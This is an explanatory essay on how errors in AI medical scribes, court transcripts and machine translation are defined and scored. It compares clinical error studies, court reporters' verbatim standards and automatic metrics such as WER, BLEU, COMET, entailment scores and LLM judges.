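A quality score gives little idea of what could happen to the patient. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026), published in *JMIR Medical Informatics*, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They assessed 356 of the drafts, all from their own visits, and rated each error's risk to the patient from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

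| Error | What the physician had to look for | Notes affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Something the physician would have put in the note | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | Inaccurate information that nobody discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | Real information from the visit that did not belong or that the AI attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
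| Bias | Content or gaps that might lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be dangerous. 22% of hallucinations received a 4 or 5, compared with 11% of omissions, though the numbers are small (nine notes to seven). Of the 356 drafts, 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error that the physician considered a serious risk, and 68% raised no concerns.

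Most of the dangerous examples could change what somebody does next. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another wrongly stated that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Others recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it, left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed, or omitted a patient's weight loss and fatigue, which can be early signs of serious illness. Lower-rated errors included an electrocardiogram recorded as an echocardiogram (2) and a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's (2).

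Some of the ratings are debatable. One physician gave a 0 to a draft that recorded substance abuse advice the doctor never gave. The error may have posed little medical risk, but it was a false record of care, and a lawyer or an insurer might take it more seriously. A false statement that a patient was on methadone, an opioid often used to treat addiction, received a 3. Another doctor could reasonably have rated it higher, since it might affect later prescriptions and how staff treat the patient. Only one physician rated each draft, so the pilot did not measure how often colleagues would have disagreed.

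Judging their own visits gave the physicians one advantage over outside raters, because they knew what they had seen and thought as well as what they had said. But they worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They were also volunteers and early adopters, and most assessed fewer than the 20 notes Taylor and colleagues had asked for. The definition of an omission depended on each doctor's habits, so a doctor who writes long notes could find a gap where a terser colleague would find none. (How much such definitions move the error rate is a question for a later section.)

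The same physicians would normally be expected to catch these errors before signing. In the vendor's data on 960 notes from the pilot, they changed a median of 9% of the words and left 15% of drafts unedited. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. An unedited draft may have been a good one that the doctor read carefully. However, one doctor in the Australian trial admitted to "just trusting what it wrote down" when unable to recall the whole consultation, and said that checking everything could take as long as writing the note. Omissions are especially easy to miss in these conditions, because if a doctor has forgotten that the patient mentioned losing weight, nothing in a fluent draft that leaves it out will remind her.

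## What does a verbatim court record preserve?

Appeal judges do not normally hear witnesses. They read a transcript of the trial court proceedings and can correct only the errors they can find in it. As California's Chief Justice Guerrero explained in *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Super. Ct* (2026), an appeal court presumes that a judgment is correct, so the person appealing must use the record to show a mistake that justifies reversing it.

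An appeal may be impossible without a transcript. In the year to March 2024, California's trial courts held over a million civil, family and probate hearings without providing any way to make an official one. The Family Violence Appellate Project, a legal nonprofit, said it had turned away dozens of abuse survivors because nobody had made a verbatim record of their hearings. ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* describes a Cleveland case in which the trial court switched on its audio system only after the prosecution had begun cross-examination. The appeals court ordered a new trial.

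Lawyers also use transcripts to impeach witnesses, which means challenging their credibility, often by showing that their story has changed. Suppose a witness says in a deposition, "I think the light was red", and at trial, "The light was green." The lawyer can read out the earlier answer, but the contradiction is weaker if the transcript keeps "I think".

A transcript must also show who said what. If the reporter puts a lawyer's suggestion under the witness's name, every word may be correct, but the witness appears to have given evidence she never gave.

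### What federal reporters may edit

The U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy* (2022) sets the rules for transcripts in federal district and bankruptcy courts. Reporters must include every word spoken, with a few exceptions. They must keep grammatical errors, contractions, misstatements, changes of thought and badly constructed sentences. If a witness says "I never seen him do nothing", the reporter may not change it to "I never saw him do anything".

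Reporters normally leave out false starts, stutters and "uhms and ahs" for readability, but they must keep them whenever omitting them "could change a statement's meaning".

By that standard, a federal reporter could often shorten "I don't, uh, I don't take the warfarin now" to "I don't take the warfarin now". A stricter reporter would object, and a court interpreter would have to keep the hesitation. An interpreter might therefore repeat a Spanish-speaking witness's "uh", and the reporter might then leave it out of the transcript.

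Whether that matters depends on what "meaning" includes. The hesitation may affect how sure the patient sounds, though it does not change the claim about warfarin. Appeal judges may not need the "uh", because they usually defer to the jury on whether a witness was believable, but a lawyer who wants to impeach the same witness a year later might.

False starts can also be hard to tell apart from changes of thought. If a witness says, "I was driving, I was in the passenger seat", the first three words look like a false start but might be an accidental admission. A reporter who removed them for readability would be making a decision about the evidence, so the safe course is to keep them.

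Some of the other rules are less intuitive:

- If a judge orders part of the testimony struck from the record, it stays in the transcript, together with the order to strike it. An appeal court can then see what the jurors heard before the judge told them to ignore it.
- Reporters summarize the swearing-in of a witness as "(The Witness Is Sworn)" instead of transcribing the oath.
- They need not transcribe a recording that someone plays in court, unless the court tells them to.
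- The lawyers, and sometimes the judge, are responsible for pointing out significant gestures and long pauses. If a lawyer mentions that a witness nodded, the reporter may add "(Nods head up and down)".
- When a witness speaks through an interpreter, the transcript contains the English interpretation. Readers assume that the witness answered in another language unless the reporter adds "(in English)".

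The last rule limits what a transcript can prove. If an interpreter turns "his car" into "her car" and nobody objects, a perfect transcript will preserve the mistake. Checking the interpretation would require a recording of the original answer.

### Full verbatim for witnesses, tidier speech for lawyers

Some transcripts follow different standards for different speakers. In *Clean Verbatim* (2025), the transcription company Parrot tells its staff to keep every utterance by a witness in a deposition but to tidy what everyone else says. The table compares its instructions with the federal rules. Some of the federal entries require interpretation, because U.S. Courts does not discuss these exact phrases.

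| What someone says | Federal courts | Parrot, if a lawyer says it | Parrot, if the witness says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Um" or "uh" | Usually omit it, unless that could change the meaning | Remove it | Keep it |
| "Can, can, can you clarify?" | Usually omit the repetition, with the same exception | Remove the repetition | Keep it |
| "We're gonna need that" | Keep "gonna", if it counts as a contraction | Change it to "going to" | Keep it |
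| "Okay. All right, what color was the car?" | Probably keep the opening words | Start at "what" | Keep it |
| A sentence that the speaker abandons for a different one | Keep it if it shows a change of thought | Remove the abandoned part | Keep it |

It makes sense to treat witnesses differently from lawyers, because a witness's answers are evidence and a lawyer's "um" rarely matters. But a witness's answer can depend on exactly how the lawyer put the question. In one of Parrot's examples, a lawyer begins, "You said you were driving", then breaks off and asks, "were you driving with the sunroof open?" The clean version keeps only the second part, so a reader wouldn't know that the lawyer had started to tell the witness what she had said earlier, which could have influenced her answer.

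Parrot also tells transcribers not to mark overlapping speech if they would remove the overlapping words anyway. That makes the transcript cleaner, but it could hide that a lawyer kept talking over a nervous witness. For body-camera footage, interviews and phone calls, Parrot requires full verbatim for every speaker. It does not explain why, but in a police interview the officer's exact words may be as important as the suspect's.

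Court reporters have argued about this kind of editing for decades. *Advisory Opinion 2001-1* (2001), from the New Mexico Board Governing the Recording of Judicial Proceedings, concerns a firm that edited a reporter's finished deposition transcript and sent it out under her signature. The firm changed nods and "uh-huhs" to "yes" and joined up questions that the witness had interrupted.

In one passage of the original, the lawyer starts to ask about an elbow injury that happened "while you were down", and the witness cuts in with "I was in Belen". The lawyer names the town only after that. In the edited version, the lawyer asks a complete question about being "down in Belen" and the witness agrees. The basic facts are the same, but the witness no longer volunteers the location, which could matter if anyone later asked whether the lawyer had suggested it.

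The firm argued that a reporter who records a nod is already interpreting it as an affirmative answer, so "yes" just makes the page easier to read. Joining the questions also saved its clients money. The reporter thought her job was to preserve what happened and that the lawyers were responsible for getting a clear answer. Her position on nods seems stronger, because people also nod to show they are following a question, and "(Nodding)" leaves both possibilities open.

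The board took no side between the two approaches, saying that court reporting schools taught both and that no direct guidelines settled the matter. An engineer who asked these professionals how to transcribe "uh-huh" would therefore have received two answers. The board did warn that joining questions could misrepresent what a witness knew. It also decided that the reporter who certifies the transcript controls the editing, but she must not make any material change that would hurt one of the parties.

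### Types of error, gaps and the certificate

Arizona's transcript manual separates errors into formatting, verbatim, punctuation and spelling. Verbatim errors concern the words themselves, such as a missing "not". Formatting errors can cost people money, because federal reporters charge by the page and a page must have 25 lines of text. U.S. Courts warns that even minor changes to the format can cause significant losses to the parties.

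These categories do not show how serious an error is. "No, officers came to the house" and "No officers came to the house" differ by one comma but give opposite accounts of what happened. Omitting "very" is a verbatim error but may make no difference to the case. Misspelling "receive" is harmless, but writing "Reid" for "Reed" might point to the wrong person.

Transcribers usually write "inaudible" or "indiscernible" when they cannot make out part of a recording. U.S. Courts considers these labels "highly undesirable" because an incomplete record is unacceptable in court. Transcribers must make every effort to avoid them and use them only when transcription is impossible.

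Pressure to avoid "inaudible" labels encourages transcribers to replay a difficult passage instead of giving up, but it could also tempt them to guess. A transcript with ten passages marked "inaudible" may be more faithful than one that fills them with plausible inventions, so counting the labels is a poor way to compare a human transcriber with software that always produces a word.

At the end of each federal transcript, the reporter or transcriber signs a certificate. The wording depends on how they made the transcript:

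- A stenographer certifies a correct transcript "from the record of proceedings".
- Someone who works from another reporter's shorthand notes certifies that the transcript is true and correct "to the best of my ability". They also state that they have no financial interest in the outcome and do not work for any of the parties.
- Someone who works from audio certifies a correct transcript "from the official electronic sound recording".

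None of these people vouches for the truth of the testimony, and a transcriber who works from audio does not vouch that the recording is complete. If the microphone was off for ten minutes, the certificate could still be accurate even though the transcript lacks that part of the hearing. The title page does at least have to state how the court recorded the proceedings and how the transcript was produced.

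Reporters can also supply a live, unedited draft, called a realtime translation. The judiciary's lawyers have advised that such drafts cannot replace certified transcripts or recordings of pleas and sentencings. Courts therefore already distinguish a draft that is useful during a hearing from a certified transcript.

### Why the accuracy percentages are not comparable

Several organizations express their accuracy standards as percentages. The National Court Reporters Association, which represents US stenographers, requires 95% accuracy on the skills tests for its basic certification. California requires 97.5% for a license. The American Association of Electronic Reporters and Transcribers (AAERT), whose members work with recordings, requires transcribers to reach 98%. Contracts for transcripts of England's Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, reportedly require 99.5%.

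The third column below assumes that each error affects one word.

| Standard | Accuracy | Errors allowed per 1,000 words | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Court Reporters Association exam | 95% | 50 | Take down dictation at up to 225 words a minute, then transcribe the notes |
| California license exam | 97.5% | 25 | Take down dictation at 200 words a minute, then transcribe the notes |
| AAERT certification | 98% | 20 | Transcribe a recording |
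| Crown Court contracts | 99.5% | 5 | Supply a finished transcript of a recorded hearing |

The American and Crown Court figures come from different conditions, so they don't show that Crown Court transcribers are ten times as accurate as American stenographers. A stenography candidate hears each sentence once, at a speed faster than most conversation, while a transcriber can replay a difficult sentence and look up names. The exam results are also minimums for entering the profession, whereas the Crown Court figure applies to work that a customer has paid for. Kristin Anderson, then president of the National Court Reporters Association, told ABA Journal that reporters aim for 99% in real proceedings.

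The percentages also depend on what counts as an error. In a dictation exam, the examiners have the script, so they can count the words a candidate got wrong, left out or added. A real hearing has no script, so anyone who audits the transcript must first decide what the witness said, and two careful listeners may disagree about a mumbled word. The auditor must also decide whether a wrong comma, a misspelled name or a wrong speaker label counts as an error, and whether it counts as much as a wrong word.

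Filler words alone can change a transcript's score substantially. The cleaned version of the warfarin sentence omits three of the nine words, so it would score 67% if the examiner's key were fully verbatim, but 100% if the key followed the usual federal practice.

Even the strictest figure allows serious mistakes. A long day in court might produce 40,000 words, and a transcript with 99.5% accuracy could contain 200 errors. Probably nobody would mind if every error were a missing "very", but a single missing "not" could be enough for an appeal.

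### The court reporters' case against AI transcripts

The National Court Reporters Association's *Emerging Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the most detailed statement of the profession's objections. The association represents people whose jobs are at risk, so it has an interest in the outcome, but some of its arguments are good.

Its first objection concerns accuracy. Speech recognition may omit a word it misrecognizes or replace it with something irrelevant. The association cites research in which error rates were nearly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, and concludes that automated transcription "has no place" in a justice system dedicated to equality. The accuracy argument has probably aged the most, since the paper relies on tests of systems that were already several years old in 2023.

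A second objection would apply even to much better software. A stenographer in the room can ask a witness to repeat an answer that a cough drowned out, which is impossible for someone transcribing the recording a week later. Software could in principle interrupt too, but a court would have to allow it.

The association also worries about who can vouch for the transcript. A stenographer certifies words she heard herself. When a hearing is recorded, someone else may transcribe it, and the file may pass through several companies first. Someone could edit the audio or insert a cloned voice, and the transcriber would have no way of knowing.

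Under Rule 80 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a transcript certified by the reporter may prove testimony "stenographically reported" at a hearing or trial. The rule does not say that only such a transcript can prove it, so the association's legal argument goes too far in claiming that transcripts by anyone other than the person who recorded the proceedings do not comply. Federal courts also use sound recordings as official records, and U.S. Courts provides a certificate for the people who transcribe them.

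Some of the association's other evidence concerns recording equipment or human typists. It describes a lawyer who lost a domestic violence case because a digital recording had failed to capture 55 pages of testimony. Better speech recognition would not have helped her, because the testimony was missing from the recording. The association also estimates that the average person takes four hours to transcribe an hour of audio, while stenographers can deliver a full day's transcript shortly after the hearing ends. That is a good argument against having people type from recordings, but software can produce a draft in minutes.

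The strongest reply is that a recording preserves more than a stenographer's notes do, including hesitation, tone and interruptions, and anyone who doubts the transcript can listen again. In *U.S. v. Smith*, the judge could correct the AI transcript's "But I need to have an attorney here" because he had the audio. If a stenographer had misheard the same words and nobody had recorded them, the parties would have had only her notes and people's memories. Tony Douglass, whose company For The Record sells recording systems to courts, makes a similar point in ABA Journal. His company links each word of its draft transcripts to the audio and video.

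California's Supreme Court has accepted part of this reply. In August 2026 it ruled unanimously for the nonprofits that had asked for electronic recording when no court reporter is available. Guerrero wrote that, as a technical matter, an accurate and reliable verbatim record does not require a court reporter. According to Daily Journal's *California Supreme Court orders electronic recording when court reporters unavailable* (2026), court reporters' organizations had argued that recordings can be less reliable. The court declined to resolve this because a recording was "better than no record at all".

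The two sides were partly making different comparisons. The association compares recording with a skilled stenographer, but many of the litigants in California had no prospect of getting one, so even a flawed recording would be an improvement for them.

The ruling is about audio, however, and a court could accept a recording as the official record without trusting an unchecked AI transcript of it. The association asks who verifies that a transcript matches the audio. A certified transcriber could check by listening to the whole recording and correcting the software's draft, which would answer much of the objection about certification. Checking would take at least an hour for every hour of testimony, unless the transcriber skipped passages that looked right.

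## What do the automatic metrics calculate?

Engineers may want to test dozens of versions of a system on the same thousand recordings, which produces too many transcripts to check by ear. They use automatic metrics, which are formulas or programs that give a rendering a numerical score. Many metrics compare the rendering with a *reference*, a version somebody prepared earlier that counts as correct. Others compare it with the source.

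The calculations below test the metrics on the patient's sentence about warfarin. The reference is the full verbatim line, "I don't, uh, I don't take the warfarin now", and capital letters and punctuation don't affect the scores.

### Word error rate

Engineers usually score speech recognition by *word error rate* (WER). A program lines up the transcript with the reference using as few edits as possible. It then counts the substitutions (S), where one word has replaced another, the deletions (D), where a word is missing, and the insertions (I), where there is an extra word. If the reference has N words,

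WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower score is better. The program counts words regardless of their meaning, so its three kinds of edit only resemble distortion, omission and addition.

| Rendering | Edits needed | WER |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaned line:** "I don't take the warfarin now" | 3 deletions | 3/9 = 33% |
| **Faulty line:** "I don't uh I do take the warfarin now" | 1 substitution | 1/9 = 11% |
| **Note:** "Not taking warfarin" | 2 substitutions, 6 deletions | 8/9 = 89% |

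The faulty line gets the best score of the three, although it tells the doctor the opposite of what the patient said. *mu-bench* (Li and Ray, 2026), a test of speech recognition on phone calls to a bank, gives a shorter example. If the speaker says "this is a cat", the transcripts "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both have a WER of 25%.

Engineers normally add up the errors in a whole set of recordings and divide by the total number of words in the references. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) points out that the result can exceed 100%, because extra words count as errors too. If a witness answers "Yes" and the software writes "Yes I did", there are two insertions for one word of speech, and the WER is 200%.

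The same paper reports a stricter version of WER, which counts each punctuation mark as a separate item and a wrong capital as an error. For example, a transcript that dropped the comma from "No, officers came to the house" would reverse the meaning, but its ordinary WER would be zero.

Before scoring, engineers usually *normalize* both texts so that "OK" and "okay" do not count as different words. According to Li and Ray, the de facto standard is the normalizer that comes with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. For English, it removes fillers and standardizes contractions. In the warfarin sentence, it would delete "uh" and change each "don't" to "do not". The reference would then have ten words and the faulty line would lack one "not", so the line's WER would be 10%.

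The Whisper normalizer removes fillers and, unlike the federal rules, makes no exception for those that affect the meaning. Court reporters argue about whether to leave fillers out, so an engineer who runs the normalizer takes a position on that question, perhaps without noticing.

The choice of reference can matter just as much. If the person who prepared it had written the cleaned line, "I don't take the warfarin now", a perfect verbatim transcript would contain three extra words, for a WER of 3/6, or 50%. The faulty line, which reverses the patient's answer, would also score 50%, because the program could match its opening "I don't" and count "uh I do" as three insertions.

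### BLEU

WER works badly for translation because two good translations of a sentence may put the same words in a different order. In 2002, Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which compares short sequences of words instead.

The program lists every sequence of one to four words in the machine's translation. For each length, it calculates the share of sequences that also occur in the reference (p₁ to p₄). Each sequence counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, "the the the the" could score 100% for single words. The program then takes the geometric mean of the four shares (the fourth root of their product).

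So far this measures only whether the words in the output belong there, and a translation could do well by being very short. BLEU therefore includes a *brevity penalty* (BP), which depends on the length of the output (c) and of the reference (r):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Higher scores are better. For the warfarin sentence, treating each rendering as if it were a translation, the steps are as follows.

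| Rendering | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned line | 6/6 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | e^(1 − 9/6) = 0.61 | 61% |
| Faulty line | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 60% |
| Note | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 | none possible | e^(1 − 9/3) = 0.14 | 0% |

Everything in the cleaned line also occurs in the reference, so it loses points only for being shorter than the reference. The faulty line has the right length, but no sequence containing "do" matches the reference, and that rules out four of its six four-word sequences. The two lines score one point apart, although they lose points for different reasons. The note scores zero because it shares no sequence longer than one word with the reference.

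These single-sentence scores are only an illustration, because Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for a corpus, a large collection of sentences. The program adds up the matches and lengths across the whole corpus before it calculates the score. If the three renderings above were a system's entire output, their combined BLEU would be about 42%, and nobody could tell from that number that one sentence had scored zero or that another had reversed its meaning.

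A BLEU score also depends on whether the reference translator chose the same words. In the theft trial described earlier, "they caught him red-handed" and "they caught him in the act" are both good interpretations of the Spanish idiom, but each would score lower if the other were the reference. Using several references at once helps, though nobody can list every good translation of a long speech.

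Several newer metrics are variations on this approach. spBLEU applies the formula to fragments of words, so it can treat languages written with and without spaces the same way. chrF compares sequences of characters, so a translation with the right word but the wrong ending gets partial credit. This is usually sensible, but chrF can also give partial credit for "do" in place of "don't", which reverses the meaning, because the two words share letters.

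### Metrics trained on human scores

Some metrics are designed to compare meaning instead of spelling. They use a language model to turn text into *vectors*, which are lists of numbers that tend to be similar for words or sentences with similar meanings. BERTScore pairs each word in the output with the word in the reference that has the most similar vector, so it can give credit for "physician" where the reference has "doctor".

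Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, went further and trained a program to predict the scores that people would give. COMET takes three texts: the source, the machine's translation and a reference. A language model turns them into the vectors s, h and r, and the program combines these into one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The sign ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position, and |h − s| is the size of the difference at each position. A small neural network converts x into a score. Training adjusts the program to reduce the average squared difference between its scores and the human ones.

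COMET thus has no built-in definition of an error. Its standard depends on the people who supplied the training scores and on what somebody asked them to judge. Rei and colleagues trained three versions:

- One predicts how much a person would have to edit a translation to correct it. The training data were 173,000 translations, mostly about information technology or the life sciences, with human corrections.
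- One predicts a score based on *severity weighting*, in which a major error counts as much as five minor ones and a critical error as much as ten. The data were 12,000 translated customer support messages.
- One learned from pairs of news translations which of the two people had rated higher.

On the second scale, an annotator would probably rate the reversed warfarin statement critical and the missing hesitation minor, if she marked the hesitation at all. People who graded customer support messages had little reason to care about a witness's "uh", so a program trained on their scores probably hasn't learned that a hesitation can matter.

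It is also hard to find out why COMET gave a particular score. A neural network produces the score without identifying which word was wrong, whereas anyone can check the BLEU calculation above by hand.

COMET makes limited use of the source. The formula for x includes the vectors for the translation and the reference, but the source appears only in comparisons with the translation. Rei and colleagues tried adding the source vector and found almost no benefit. They suspected that the reference held the most important information. If a reference translator had left out a patient's allergy, a faithful translation might well score lower for including it.

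### Entailment scores

A *factual consistency score* measures how far the source supports the statements in an output. Engineers often calculate it with a model trained to recognize *entailment*, which means that one text follows from another. The model reads the source and a sentence from the rendering and estimates the probability of three possible relationships. For the warfarin sentence, they would be:

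- **Entailed:** "The patient is not taking warfarin."
- **Contradicted:** "The patient is taking warfarin."
- **Neutral:** "The patient stopped warfarin because of nosebleeds." The patient might have done so, but never mentioned nosebleeds.

The simplest score for a whole rendering is the average probability of entailment across its n sentences:

entailment score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

A good entailment model should give the faulty line a very low score, because "I don't, uh, I do take the warfarin now" reads as a person correcting herself and contradicts the source. This is an advantage over WER and BLEU. The cleaned line should get full marks because "I don't take the warfarin now" follows from the longer version, so losing the hesitation doesn't affect the score. That suits a clinic, but a court interpreter who left out the hesitation would have failed to convey part of the testimony.

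Two engineers who both report "factual consistency" may be measuring different things. In *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering*, AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models answer questions about patients' records. They defined factual consistency as the probability that an answer does not contradict an expert-approved one, and called the probability of entailment "factual precision". The invented nosebleeds would score high on the first measure and low on the second. A hospital buying an AI scribe with a high consistency score would need to know which measure the vendor used.

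Entailment scores do not always work this well in practice. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) used three language models to produce 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials, written for doctors, patients and insurers. An entailment model then compared each summary sentence with the trial's official record. To check the scores, one annotator rated 51 summaries against the records on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

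The best of three entailment-based scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the annotator's overall ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings of the summaries were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be moderately strong or almost absent.

The entailment score did worse on unsupported claims, the most serious problem the annotator found, with an average rating of 1.55 out of 3. Its correlation with those ratings was −0.06, effectively zero. Williams explains that an invented claim may score high if it is plausible and does not contradict the record.

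That explanation doesn't quite fit the definition of entailment, because a claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts should be neutral and get a low score. The problem may be the particular model, which was small and gave the summaries average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, even though the annotator thought they mostly handled statistics well. A model that scores nearly everything low can't do much to separate invented sentences from faithful ones. The study is therefore better evidence against trusting an unchecked entailment model than against the general method. Because it had only one annotator, it also can't show how much of the disagreement came from the annotator's own habits.

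Williams then used the score to test whether giving the language models related research abstracts as background improved their summaries. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is tiny, and the score had shown no ability to detect unsupported claims, so the rise does not show that the summaries contained fewer inventions.

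### Precision and coverage

Another approach is to split a rendering into small claims and check them one by one. "Left leg pain since long-haul flight on Friday" contains at least three: the patient has pain in the left leg, it began with a flight, and the flight was on Friday. This makes it possible to calculate two different scores:

precision = supported claims in the rendering / all claims in the rendering

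coverage = source facts included in the rendering / all relevant facts in the source

Suppose a consultation establishes 25 facts and the note makes 10 claims, each correctly stating a different one of those facts. The note's precision is 10/10, or 100%, and its coverage is 10/25, or 40%.

Engineers often call coverage *recall*, and some use "faithfulness" for precision alone. In one part of their evaluation, AlMannaa and colleagues defined *completeness* as how much of the approved answer a model's answer included, and *faithfulness* as whether the model's answer contained only information that the approved one supported. By that definition, the note with 10 claims would be perfectly faithful. An interpreter who conveyed 40% of what a witness said flawlessly and left out the rest would have broken every code of conduct described earlier.

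Accuracy and completeness are worth scoring separately because a summary can be accurate but incomplete, and a combined score would not show whether the problem was errors or omissions. But a clinician who reads "100% faithful" in a product brochure may assume that nothing important is missing.

A note can score high on both precision and coverage and still contain a dangerous error. If it makes 25 claims about the 25 facts and gets 24 right, it scores 96% on both. The wrong claim might be that the patient is taking warfarin. Unless the metrics weight errors by severity, it counts the same as a mistake about which day the patient flew home.

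Coverage also requires a list of the facts that the rendering should have included. In the earlier example of a patient with leg pain, a very literal person might list the beauty of Australia and the dreadful flight, and a good medical note would then lose marks for leaving them out. A good note could also lose marks on precision if the checker has only the recording. The doctor measured the calves silently, so the note's record of that measurement would count as an unsupported claim.

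Some claim-checking programs measure factuality instead of faithfulness. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that splits a medical answer into claims such as "dry cough is a symptom of bronchiectasis". The program looks up the terms in a database of 3.4 million medical concepts, scores each claim by how the database connects them, and averages the scores. The database can help confirm that warfarin prevents clots, but it doesn't record whether a particular patient takes it.

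The average also leaves out any claim whose terms the program can't find. Zhou and colleagues chose this as the cautious option, since the program then scores only what it can check. As a result, a drug with an invented name would probably not lower the score.

### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that grades another system's output by following written instructions, often a *rubric* (a list of criteria). An engineer can change the standard by rewriting the rubric, without training a new metric.

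Li and Ray's judge compares a transcript of a caller's words with a reference and grades it as having a significant error, a minor error or no error. An error is *significant* if it changes the meaning or misspells any part of a name, email address, code or similar detail. It is *minor* if some words differ but the sentence still means the same thing. Their *utterance error rate* is the percentage of utterances with a significant error, averaged over five languages.

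Under this rubric, the faulty warfarin line should count as a significant error. The cleaned line would have at most a minor error, and the same is probably true of the note, despite its WER of 89%. A court could also classify the loss of a witness's hesitation as significant, in which case the cleaned line would contain a significant error.

The rule about names and codes exists because a bank's software can't find an account if one character is wrong. When callers gave names or codes, the systems that Li and Ray tested had a lower WER than on other speech (15.0% versus 18.7%) but a much higher utterance error rate (28.6% versus 17.0%). The utterance error rate is more relevant to a customer trying to block a stolen card.

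To check the judge, Li and Ray asked one native speaker of each language to grade transcripts, 1,847 in all. They measured agreement on significant errors with *kappa*, which is 0 if two graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for the judge and 0.53 for a rule that counted any remaining difference in wording as a significant error.

That rule is a harsh way to use WER. When Li and Ray instead chose the most favourable cut-off, which let small differences pass, kappa rose to 0.67. The human graders and the judge also worked from the same descriptions of the three grades. The result is good evidence that the judge can apply a rubric much as a person would, but someone with different priorities might have written a different rubric.

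The judge cost $1.62 per thousand transcripts, and only 0.3% of its verdicts changed when Li and Ray repeated the test. A smaller model cost 4 cents per thousand but found 58% of the significant errors, compared with the judge's 76%. The judge model also normalized the transcripts before grading them. It could see the reference while it did this, and it changed 12 of 263 significant errors into the correct text, so those errors were no longer there when it graded the transcripts.

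*Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a more detailed translation judge called TransRubric. It lists each problem in a translation, labels its type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100. This removes one of COMET's main disadvantages, because an engineer can see which problems the judge found.

Tencent's team also argues that TransRubric is much more consistent than people. Ten annotators scored 651 translations, and TransRubric scored the same translations ten times. For a typical translation, the standard deviation was 15.57 points among the annotators and 3.31 across the TransRubric runs. But this compares the variation between different people with the variation between repeated runs of one judge. A fairer test would have had one annotator score the translations ten times, or used ten unrelated models. A judge can also be consistent and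 wrong, for example if it overlooks a missing "not" every time.

The choice of judge can affect how systems rank. TransRubric averages the scores of two language models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also among the systems that Tencent's team tested. When it could reason before answering, it had the highest average TransRubric score for general translation. On another metric with a different judge, it came fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 came first. This is a good reason to use a judge that isn't one of the systems being tested, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model is biased towards its own translations, because the two metrics differ in other ways.

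### What engineers use the scores for

Engineers originally intended these metrics to tell developers quickly whether a change had improved a system, not to certify that a translation was good enough for a hospital. Downie and Moorkens (2026), in *What do the metrics mean?*, trace the first ones for machine translation to a US defence research programme that wanted to avoid the cost, delay and subjectivity of human evaluation.

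Even a crude metric can work well for that. Suppose an update raises a speech recognizer's WER from 8% to 12% on the same recordings. The engineers know within hours that something has probably gone wrong. The references contain "uh", which the software never writes, but this hardly affects the comparison because the old version was penalized for the same omission. It matters much more if someone compares the product with a competitor's that keeps "uh".

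Li and Ray found that Google's speech recognizer had an utterance error rate of 11.9% on complete recordings and 16.3% when transcribing live. A company planning to use it during phone calls would want to know that, and asking people to grade thousands of transcripts from every product would be slow and expensive. Metrics that label errors can be even more informative. Tencent's team found omissions or additions in 21.2% of the previous model's translations of real-world text, and reported that the new model cut that share by 74%.

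Averages over a whole test set are also steadier than individual outputs. When Li and Ray sent the same audio to OpenAI's recognizer twice, 45% of the transcripts changed in some way, but the error rate moved by no more than 0.4 percentage points. An engineer can rely on the average to choose between systems, but it doesn't show whether a particular patient's transcript is one of the bad ones.

The scores become less useful for comparing systems when developers build a system around them. Some translation systems produce several candidates and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might be biased in favour of such systems, and said that a human ranking would replace the automatic one. WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation software, decided not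 to publish a preliminary automatic ranking for its 2026 competition and planned to have people evaluate every system except any that were obviously broken (WMT, 2026).

Downie and Moorkens object more fundamentally that all these metrics treat quality as a relationship between two texts and ignore what the rendering is for. This is a serious problem for measuring the quality of interpreting as a whole, which includes whether the people in the room understood each other. It is less of a problem for measuring faithfulness, which is a relationship between a rendering and its source. But the purpose still determines which parts of the source the rendering must preserve, and a rubric can specify that purpose, while WER and BLEU have no input for it.

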